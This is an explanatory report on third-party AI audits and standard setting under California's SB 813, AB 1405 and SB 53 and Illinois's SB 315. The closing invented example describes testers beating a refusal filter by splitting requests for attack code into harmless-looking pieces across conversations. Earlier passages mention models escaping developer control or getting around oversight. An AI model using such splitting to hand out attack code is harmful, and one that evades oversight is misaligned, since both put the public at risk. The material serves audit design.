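# Third-party AI auditors and the public bodies that set their standards

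## What a third-party AI audit is and who takes part in it

A third-party AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the procedures that keep it under control, by someone separate from the company that built or runs it. The auditor compares what the company (the auditee) does with a criterion set in advance, which may be a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises, and reports any differences. Until recently, developers in the United States could choose whether to have their most advanced models audited. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual audits of the largest developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Two months later California enacted two laws on who may carry out AI audits and who counts as an expert in assessing AI risk.

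The main reason to use an outside assessor is that a company grading its own safety tests has a financial interest in the result. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, says outside assessors could reduce this conflict of interest and bring in expertise the company lacks. It also lists problems that independence does not solve. It is very hard to build a test that measures what the assessor wants to measure, it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

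### Reviews, evaluations, audits and certificates

Reviews differ first in who carries them out. In a first-party review a company examines its own work, as when a developer's staff test a model before release. A second-party review comes from someone with a stake in using the product: a hospital trying out a diagnostic system before buying it, say. A third-party reviewer neither made the system nor stands to use it. Payment does not disqualify the reviewer. Companies ordinarily pay for their own financial audits, and under AB 1405, the California law whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a forbidden interest. (The wording of that statute can confuse. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", and there the third party is the client.)

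Evaluations and audits also differ in what the reviewer does. An evaluator gives a model tasks, measures how it performs and reports the result. An auditor checks whether a stated criterion has been met. Suppose a developer has promised in writing to test, before each release, whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen. An evaluator would run that test and report a score. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the test, whether it tested the version it later released, and whether its records support the result it published. The developer could pass this audit even if its model's score was alarming, because it promised only to run the test.

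California's statutes lean towards the audit in this narrow sense. A "covered AI audit" in AB 1405 assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so it directly examines how the company manages a model and not necessarily the model itself. But the companion law, SB 813, creates the independent verification organisation (IVO), whose work is much closer to evaluation. According to the bill's text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks an AI system poses and in choosing the metrics for doing so. California therefore uses the word "auditor" for both tracing a company's records and measuring what a model can do, which call for rather different skills.

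Certification is a written declaration by a certifying body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. The body can usually withdraw the declaration later. The 2025 versions of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI models in this way, but the enacted law creates no such certificate. Accreditation is a formal finding by a recognised accreditor that an auditing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial. AB 1405 requires auditors to tell the state about any relevant accreditations they hold, but does not require them to hold any.

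### The five roles

An audit system needs a standard setter, a body that decides who can be an auditor, the auditors, the organizations they audit, and an enforcer. Financial auditing is the oldest and most familiar example, and the California legislature borrowed from it directly.

When a private California company has its accounts audited, the accounting firm is the auditor and the company is the auditee. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, writes the rules on how the accountant must work, including rules on independence and competence. A separate body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules on how the company must draw up its accounts. The California Board of Accountancy, a public body, licenses accountants, investigates complaints about the firm's work, and disciplines auditors.

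Auditors' concern for their reputation is supposed to partly replace enforcement. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency laws, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed when the fraud came out. The article argues that auditors have a reason to be careful because a single fraud can destroy them. But the example also shows that this isn't always enough, since Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great reputation to lose.

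The same roles exist in AI, but some are only partly filled. California's Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, will admit auditors by keeping a public registry of them and designating some as IVOs. The auditors may be accounting firms, specialist companies, universities or nonprofits. The auditees are the companies that develop or use AI systems.

The enforcer punishes companies that break the law and disciplines auditors who do bad work. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can punish companies, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). In California, the Government Operations Agency may remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's Attorney General, while the Board of Accountancy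 investigates auditors who are licensed accountants.

The standard setter's role is the weakest. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification that matters a great deal because the field is so young. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards, but legislators removed the commission on 24 August 2026, a change that BSA, a software trade association, welcomed in a letter on the bill. Where no outside standard exists, the auditor has to rely on the text of the law and on whatever the auditee has promised to do.

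### What large developers must publish under SB 53

For the biggest AI companies, many of those promises come from an earlier California law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

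Such a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model escaping the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

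The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
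- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- revising the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- running internal governance that makes sure all this happens
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

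Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the full text for five years. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

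An auditor with access to internal records could check most of this, including whether the framework covers all ten matters, whether the company carried out the assessments it describes, and whether the published summary matches what its staff found. Judging whether the thresholds are any good is much harder, because SB 53 leaves them to the developer and so gives an auditor little to judge them against. A company could set a lenient threshold, stay under it, publish everything on time and be in compliance. To that extent, unlike a company preparing its financial accounts, the developer sets the standard it is audited against.

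SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier draft, preserved by CalMatters, would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the enacted text dropped that requirement. It kept the item on third parties, which a developer can satisfy by describing its approach, without hiring anyone.

### Outside review before the audit laws

People were auditing algorithms long before there were statutes about it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by legislative staff, gives an example from the 1980s, when American Airlines extended its flight-booking program to other airlines. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, and the airline's president defended this to congressional investigators as the whole point of building the program.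 In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, rated Black people as riskier than white people even after controlling for prior crimes, age and gender. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed.

ProPublica and the Twitter users examined the systems from outside, using their outputs. That method can catch a biased score or a badly cropped photograph. The committee's staff point out that this method works much less well when many factors feed into one decision. It also cannot show whether a developer followed its own safety procedures before a release.

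Finding that out takes the developer's cooperation, and outside review of frontier models has mostly been by invitation, with the developer choosing the evaluators and deciding what they could see. Developers' written commitments also left them considerable discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that graded companies' published safety policies, gave Anthropic's policy 90 percent for sharing evaluation results with relevant parties but only 50 percent for third-party replication of the tests on its safeguards. Anthropic had promised to release key materials and seek input from outside experts, but not to have outsiders repeat the tests.

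Voluntary frameworks gave companies some common vocabulary. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in 2023 and is now updating. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Companies can also obtain certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI released the same year. The Transparency Coalition overlooks this standard when it calls NIST's framework the only generally recognised one of its kind, but it is right that state legislators have treated NIST's work as a baseline. Auditors have trouble using NIST's framework because it describes good practice without setting pass marks, and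 no company has to follow it.

The main push for something firmer in California came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of researchers whose report Newsom had commissioned. In June 2025 Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on its behalf, advocating an approach that National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) sums up as "trust but verify". Trust would rest on public disclosure of risks, safeguards, security practices and pre-release testing. The panel called third-party risk assessment essential for verification, according to Inside Global Tech's *California frontier AI working group issues final report on frontier model regulation* (2025). It also recognised that outside evaluators depend on developers for access and permission,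 and discussed a safe harbour to legally protect researchers who test systems in good faith.

SB 53 enacted much of the disclosure half. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents his law as the other half in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which says it codifies one of the panel's primary recommendations. That description seems generous, because SB 813 sets up a way to recognise expert assessors but doesn't require any company to use one, and neither it nor AB 1405 contains a safe harbour for uninvited researchers.

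At least one large developer now wants more than compliance audits. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought governments and companies should first experiment to learn what worked. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee's staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He compared the arrangement, which would include the power to block a release, to aircraft regulation. The Illinois law requires an audit of compliance rather than an evaluation of models, though Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) still treats it as a real break with laws that rely on developers' own reports.

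Virginia has moved more slowly. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) ordered a study of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and, if so, whether the state should license them.

| State and law | Signed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, HB 797 | 8 April 2026 | Orders a study of an IVO framework and possible licensing, due by 1 November 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 |
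| California, SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | Directs a state agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028; requires no company to undergo an audit |
| California, AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Creates a registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from covered AI audits |

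## Choosing who sets the standards

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and a state that wants AI audits has to decide who will write it. The state can let private bodies write the standards and only approve the bodies. It can create a standing public commission to write them. Or it can tell an existing agency to review standards that others have written and use the good ones. Successive versions of California's SB 813 included all three arrangements between March 2025 and September 2026, so the arguments about each are on the public record.

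Private bodies can draw on more expertise than government and move faster. Most people who know how to test an advanced model work outside government, and a private body can revise a standard in weeks, while a legislature might need a year. Several private bodies can also try different methods at once.

A commission has a better claim than a private firm to decide how much risk the public should bear. The question is partly political, and public appointees are easier to hold to account for the answer than a firm that depends on developers' fees. A commission also gives every auditor the same standard, so readers can compare audits.

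Borrowing existing standards is the cheapest option, and it spares a company that sells the same model everywhere from having to meet a separate Californian test. International standards organisations have already assembled more experts than a state could hire. However, this option only works where a suitable standard already exists, and few exist for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

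### Regulatory markets

The proposal to have private bodies regulate AI under public supervision comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They introduced it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). They thought legislatures and agencies lacked the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation left companies answerable to nobody.

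In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Private firms apply for a licence to act as regulators and must show that their methods will achieve that outcome. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from a licensed firm, but can choose which one. The firms compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any firm whose clients miss the target. The 2019 paper works through the case of commercial drones, whose AI models an attacker might fool with doctored inputs.

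Hadfield and Clark's scheme is attractive because officials can measure results without knowing how to produce them. This works well for drones, which crash often enough for officials to measure the crash rate, but less well for catastrophic risk. If a private regulator's clients go five years without a catastrophe, the regulator may be good or merely lucky. The government can find out only by judging the regulator's methods, which requires the expertise it lacked in the first place. Competition among regulators also creates a risk that companies will choose the most lenient one. The scheme relies on the government to police the regulators, so it reduces the need for public expertise but can't remove it.

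### Private standard-writers under the Attorney General

SB 813 would originally have made occupational therapists keep patient records for ten years instead of seven, according to CalMatters. In March 2025 McNerney replaced that text with a plan for private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs), to write safety standards and certify AI models against them. The bill's sponsor, the outside group that promoted it, was Fathom, a nonprofit that researches AI policy.

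The bill deliberately resembled a regulatory market. Hadfield herself praised it in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, as a way to combine private expertise and flexibility with public oversight. In the same release, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, argued that agencies as they operate today would find it extremely difficult to keep up with AI.

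Under this version, the Attorney General could designate a private body as an MRO for three years at a time. An applicant had to submit a plan for dealing with cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of the developer's control. If the Attorney General found that the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", the MRO could set its own requirements and certify the models that met them. It would withdraw certificates from models that fell short, and report every year to the Legislature and the Attorney General on whether the available tests and safeguards were adequate.

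Two differences from Hadfield and Clark's scheme weakened the bill. First, no company had to use an MRO, though developers were expected to seek certification because it would help them in court if someone sued over an injury. Second, the state set no measurable outcome, leaving the Attorney General to decide what was "acceptable" one applicant at a time. A later amendment in 2025 narrowed that discretion by requiring the Attorney General to write regulations on the minimum contents of a plan and on conflicts of interest. But two MROs could still have held developers to different standards, and a developer could have chosen the more lenient one.

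In January 2026 McNerney changed the supervisor. A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, inside the Government Operations Agency, would take over the Attorney General's role, and the private bodies became IVOs. The bill no longer offered developers an advantage in court. The Senate's floor analysis of that month lists the commission's duties. It would designate IVOs, compare their standards with those from other sources, point out gaps, keep a public registry, advise the Governor and state agencies, and report to the Legislature every two years. The IVOs would still set the requirements and certify the models. (The analysis also gives IVOs the power to adopt regulations, which would have been a remarkable thing to hand to private bodies, but the bill's own digest gives that power to the commission.)

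Fathom defended the plan by citing three precedents: the Financial Accounting Standards Board, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. LEED fits the plan well because it is a private scheme that builders may choose to use. The other two are, if anything, better precedents for a single standard setter than for several competing ones. The Financial Accounting Standards Board is also private, but it writes one set of rules for everyone, and companies cannot choose a different board. NIST is a federal agency.

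By then SB 813 had opponents both in industry, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade association TechNet, and among industry's critics, including the Consumer Attorneys of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. TechNet objected that the framework lacked clear incentives and sufficient guardrails. The Senate still passed the bill, by 31 votes to 7.

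### The seven-member commission

In June 2026 McNerney partnered with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was carrying AB 1405, the bill on registering auditors. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, another release from the senator's office, announced a new plan in which the commission would write voluntary standards and registered auditors would apply them. Private bodies would no longer set the standards, though outside experts could still propose some for the commission to consider.

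The commission also moved to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which opened on 1 July 2026 under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The agency had until 1 July 2027 to set up the seven-member commission. On 1 July 2026 the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to change who would fill three of the seats. The table follows the committee staff's analysis.

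| Seat | Who would fill it, June 2026 | Who would fill it after the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| A business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| A business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| An academic with experience researching AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
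| Workers' legal and economic interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | President of the California Board of Accountancy, or a designee | Governor, choosing a practising accountant with experience of assurance work on AI and technology |
| The state's lawyers | Attorney General, or a designee | Attorney General, or a designee |

Appointed members would serve four years and could serve again. Neither business seat was reserved for a company that builds models, so a bank or a supermarket chain that uses AI would have qualified.

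The commission's main job was to write standards at two levels, one for meeting state law and one for going well beyond it. It had to begin by examining what government agencies, standards organisations, auditors and companies had already published, and give priority to systems that state law covered. It would publish each standard on the agency's website with its date, its level, the kind of system it applied to and any law it was based on. It could also run voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked.

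The commission would also write the procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register, and the criteria for deciding which auditors were expert enough to become IVOs. The agency would designate the IVOs. The bill set a deadline for creating the commission but none for its first standard, so auditors might have waited a long time for one.

Apart from the seats, the July amendments mostly tied the commission more closely to existing practice. Members would have to draw on the work of accounting and auditing bodies, align their standards with existing ones where practicable, and let companies reuse reports prepared for similar requirements. They would also have to consult outside groups "as appropriate", which had been optional, and consider whether a prospective IVO had competent staff and could manage conflicts of interest. The committee also required the commission to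 review its standards "regularly" instead of at least once a year, because staff worried that as standards accumulated, the commission would be constantly reviewing them.

### The objections and the replies

Encode, an AI advocacy group, supported the bill on condition that the Legislature got a meaningful share of the appointments, so that no single branch of government could dominate the commission. McNerney agreed to give one seat each to the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. But the same amendments also gave the Governor the accountancy seat, so the Governor's appointments fell only from five to four, still a majority of the seven members.

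The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set the standards. AI is used in hospitals, banks, power grids and schools, and established standards organisations take many years and thousands of specialists to write standards for such fields. The objection has some force, because the membership rules required only the academic and, after July, the accountant to have any experience of assessing AI or researching its safety.

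But a standard-setting board doesn't need to contain all the expertise it uses. The Financial Accounting Standards Board also has seven members, and relies on its staff and outside advisers for expertise its members lack. The Chamber's complaint would be stronger if it were about resources. Members of the accounting board work full time on one subject with a large staff, while SB 813 contained nothing about staff and covered every use of AI. The Assembly committee's staff saw the problem and suggested building up the commission's staff, or having working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the full commission. The amended bill did neither, and kept working groups only to gather the views of interested parties.

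The Chamber's other objection was about procedure. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a state agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. People who object can then go to court. SB 813 did not specify whether the commission had to follow this process. It was also unclear whether the standards were meant to be advice, an unofficial benchmark for regulators, or requirements a company might have to meet under another law.

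This seems to be the Chamber's strongest point. A formally voluntary standard can matter a great deal if judges and customers start to treat it as the mark of a careful company. The committee's staff suggested putting the commission's standards through the Act's procedures, but the July text left the question open.

Procedural safeguards that answered the Chamber's objections would have slowed the commission, and supporters wanted it mainly for its speed. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements written into a statute can be obsolete before anyone implements them, whereas a standing body can keep updating its standards. This is a persuasive argument against writing test methods into law, but it doesn't show that a commission would be fast. One compromise, which SB 813 did not include, would be to require formal rulemaking for the main decisions, such as which risks an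 audit must cover, and let the commission revise the technical tests more freely.

TechNet complained that California was acting alone. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill, HB 628, and Connecticut's SB 5 involved a pilot programme, so a developer might face several technically incompatible definitions of best practice. The July amendments on alignment and reuse of reports only partly addressed this, because a Californian standard for exceeding Californian law would always differ somewhat from other states' standards.

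When they opposed AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade associations complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. They later opposed a commission that would write some. Their position was more coherent than it first appears, because they wanted established national and international organisations to write the standards instead. The drawback is that this takes a long time. The Chamber itself said "many years", though it counted this as a strength.

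### The end of the commission

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides which bills are worth their cost, approved SB 813 by 11 votes to 3 on 13 August 2026 and kept the commission. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists one change to the bill, the removal of "contingency language" that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405 becoming law. Eleven days after the vote, McNerney's own amendments deleted the commission and both levels of standards.

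McNerney's office did not mention the commission when it announced the signing, let alone explain why it had gone, so the reason is a matter of inference. Cost is a weak explanation. At the same hearing the Appropriations Committee made another proposed body, a redistricting commission for San Bernardino, wait for money in the state budget. It could have done the same to the AI commission and did not. (The Governor's office may have had its own worries about cost, of course.)

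Overlap with another bill probably played some part. AB 1709, by Assemblymember Lowenthal, proposed an e-Safety Advisory Commission. To avoid creating two similar bodies, SB 813 provided that if AB 1709 passed with its commission intact, the seven-member AI commission would not be created and the e-Safety commission would do its work instead.

AB 1709, which stops online platforms from offering addictive features to children under 16, became law on 10 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) shows that the law's commission would have been a poor substitute for the AI commission. Its seven unpaid members must have expertise in fields such as paediatrics, child psychology, education and online safety. The Governor appoints four, and the Speaker, the leader of the Senate and the Attorney General appoint one each. The commission is "purely advisory" and covers age checks, harmful design and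 the safety of minors, but not AI audits. If SB 813 had kept its clause, this group would have been responsible for writing standards for auditing frontier models. Legislators therefore had good reason to change the bill in August, but they could have solved the problem by deleting the clause and keeping the AI commission.

The commission's removal was most likely a compromise with industry. It resolved the Chamber's two main objections, and BSA welcomed it. The same amendments added a statement that no company has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate AI in California. The final votes also fit this explanation. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that on 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate agreed with no votes against. The votes are only circumstantial evidence, though, because the January bill that seven senators had opposed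 differed from the final one in many other ways.

Some summaries of SB 813 are outdated or inaccurate. In mid-September, the bill-tracking service GovBuddy still described the commission from the January version of the bill, directly above the text of the law, which does not create one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", although SB 813 imposes none.

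### What the Government Operations Agency has to do

The enacted law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop an application process for IVOs, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also publish the requirements and criteria, and review them regularly afterwards. The framework is voluntary and flexible, as Sen. Jerry McNerney says.

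The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards to work out who is qualified to be an IVO. It does not have to write its own standard for auditing an AI system, or choose an existing one and make every IVO use it. Instead, each applicant must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency takes these into account in deciding whether to designate it.

This brings back much of the original plan, in which private bodies chose the test and the state approved the bodies. Suppose two IVOs assess how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack. One might give the model hacking exercises, while the other watches skilled people use it to try to break into a practice network. They could reach different conclusions, and the law provides no way to decide which is right. This loses the commission's main advantage, a common standard, though the stakes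 are lower than in 2025 because an IVO's favourable assessment is not a state-backed certificate.

Instead of a commission, the law requires the agency to convene working groups. The agency must gather their views on which standards to identify and how to write its procedures and criteria, then report their findings to the Legislature. The law doesn't specify how many groups there will be, how large they will be, how the agency picks members, how long members serve or when the report is due. The groups have no vote. The agency makes the decisions, and the Governor appoints its head, so Encode's worry about one branch of government having too much influence applies more strongly to the law than to the bill Encode was criticising.

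The balance of interests has shifted too. Working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. This has some merit because rivals can correct one another's claims about what is technically feasible. But workers and civil society, who each had a seat and a vote on the proposed commission, now appear only on a list of groups that the agency must consult "as appropriate". Accountants were also on that list on 24 August, but later amendments removed them before the final vote. They can still take part if they register as AI auditors.

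The law also does not settle the Chamber's procedural question. It does not exempt the agency from the Administrative Procedure Act, and criteria that decide who can become an IVO look much more like binding rules than voluntary safety standards do. The agency will therefore probably have to put the criteria through public comment, which would leave less time to write them before the deadline.

The law is firmer than the June bill in that it sets a deadline for finishing the criteria, while the bill set none for producing a standard. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods, but the first isn't due until at least twelve months after the IVO is designated. If the agency takes all the time the law allows, the Legislature won't see how any IVO works until 2029.

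### Other states and Congress

McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country, and the closest measures in other states don't create a body like the abandoned commission. Illinois requires audits from 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline, but has not set up a body to write the standards. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that works in accounting because the profession has institutions that decide what is generally accepted. Virginia has ordered a study, and Ohio's HB 628 was still a proposal when TechNet cited it.

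The proposal most similar to the commission is the federal Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems. The centre would also license IVOs, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and conduct some evaluations itself. This would answer TechNet's complaint about a patchwork if the states adopted the federal standards. It would also put one agency in charge of both writing standards and licensing IVOs, whereas California's June bill gave standard-writing to a commission and left designation to a department.

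## Writing minimum and advanced standards

Whoever writes a standard for AI audits has to decide how demanding to make it. The mid-2026 versions of SB 813 would have had the proposed commission write two kinds of standard, a minimum compliance standard to show whether a system met California law and an advanced safety standard to identify systems that did much better than the law required. Legislators dropped both before anyone had written them. The definitions still raise the question, for any state that wants AI audits, of whether the auditor should check a company's procedures, the behaviour of its models, or both.

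### The June definitions and the July redraft

According to the Assembly committee staff's summary, the bill's text of 16 June 2026 defined a minimum compliance standard as criteria for deciding whether an AI system meets the "safety, efficacy, reliability, and security requirements" of state law. An advanced safety standard required a system to substantially exceed the minimum requirements, incorporate emerging best practices, and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" that promote the same four qualities. A system that still behaved dangerously would not qualify even if the company adopted every recommended practice, and a clean record would not make up for outdated practices.

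The June minimum was flawed because it measured the AI system, while some of California's AI laws mainly regulate the company. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. An auditor using the June definition could have examined a model closely and learned little about whether its developer had broken SB 53.

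The July redraft fixed this by splitting the minimum in two. The auditor would check the "operational effectiveness" of the AI system and the "design and implementation of internal controls", and both had to meet the requirements of state law. An internal control is a procedure or mechanism that a company uses to make sure it does what it is supposed to do, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. The check on controls would have mattered most for SB 53. The check on the system would have mattered more for SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, because an auditor could test whether the chatbot actually gives those users a crisis line number.

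The June bill also listed what an advanced standard had to cover. The commission had to include criteria for assessing, in a system in operation:

- its safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness
- the reasonably foreseeable risks of developing, deploying, operating, using or misusing it
- the adequacy of the measures for preventing, reducing and responding to those risks
- whether it has reached and kept a level of risk that is appropriate to its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of the harms
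- whether it needs ongoing monitoring, periodic reassessment or some other review after release
- whether the company responsible has implemented and followed appropriate internal safety standards and protocols

In July the author added any other criteria found in state law, and required all the criteria to be "objective and clearly defined". The level of risk would have been the hardest criterion to define this way, because two experts can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk is appropriate. The commission would have needed to choose a number to make the criterion objective, and that choice is partly political.

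By August, in the last text before the deletion, which CalMatters preserves, the list applied to "standards" in general and not only to advanced ones. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a minimum standard, because a standard that only tests compliance with state law can't require an appropriate level of risk where the law sets none. The drafters may have meant the criteria to apply to minimum standards only to the extent that state law covered them, but they did not say so.

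### Controls that exist, controls that work and safe outcomes

Suppose a developer builds a filter to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. An auditor can confirm that the filter exists by reading its specification and checking that it is switched on. To confirm that it works, the auditor has to send it dangerous requests and check several months of records to see whether it kept blocking them after each software update. Even a working filter may not prevent harm, because a user may get the same instructions from another of the developer's models, or a thief may copy the model's weights and run them without the filter.

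Accountants similarly distinguish a control's design from its operation. A control has a design flaw if it would not prevent the problem even if everyone followed it. It has an operating flaw if the design is sound but staff skip steps, or lack the authority or skill to carry them out. An auditor can judge design on a single day, from documents and a demonstration, but needs records from a longer period to judge operation. Companies that store other firms' data already buy both kinds of check. A "type 1" report covers the design of their security controls on a given date, and a "type 2" report also covers how well the controls worked over a period of months.

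Accountants use "operating effectiveness" to describe a control, but SB 813's July definition applied "operational effectiveness" to the AI system and mentioned only "design and implementation" for controls. Read strictly, the definition would have required the auditor to confirm that a control was well designed and in place, but not that it kept working. That reading is probably wrong for SB 53, because a developer that ignores its own framework for six months has broken the law however good the design was. The commission would still have had to resolve this ambiguity before anyone could use the definition.

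Safe outcomes are harder to establish than working controls, because a harm can come from a part of the company that the auditor never looked at. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error: the auditor is right about the thing examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved flagship model and misses a riskier one that staff use internally.
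- The developer changes the system after the audit, for example by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat helps with it step by step as part of an automated agent.
- The developer protects its public product well and its stored model weights badly.

An advanced standard under SB 813 would have been vulnerable to some of these errors, because its criteria applied to one "AI system or model in operation". The criterion on internal safety protocols let the commission examine the rest of the company, but did not require it to examine all of the company's models.

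### A hypothetical example: one release review at both levels

*The company and figures in this example are invented.* Northway is a large frontier developer, so SB 53 requires its framework to describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model. In its framework, Northway promises that staff will test whether each new model writes working attack code (software for breaking into other people's computers), and that a five-member safety committee will then decide in writing whether the safeguards are adequate. Northway may not release a model without the committee's approval. It released three models last year.

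| | Minimum compliance standard | Advanced safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Northway carried out the promised review before each release | The safeguards on the released model stop people from obtaining working attack code, and continue to do so |
| Evidence | Test logs showing the model version, committee minutes, dated approvals, release records and interviews with committee members | The same records, plus 1,000 requests for attack code that the auditor disguises in ways Northway has not seen, with a new round every three months and after any change to the safeguards |
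| Pass mark | All three releases have a written approval, dated before release and based on tests of the version released | No more than 10 of the 1,000 requests produce working code in any round |
| Result | Pass: the committee approved all three models in time | Fail: 120 requests produce working code in the first round |

Northway's own staff had sent the model 500 plainly worded requests, and it refused 495 of them. The committee reviewed the results and approved the release. The auditor's testers split each request into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations, which Northway had never tried. The committee did its job and would have blocked a model with bad results, but it approved one with weak safeguards because the tests it relied on were too easy. SB 53 lets the developer choose the tests, so Northway broke neither its promise nor the law.

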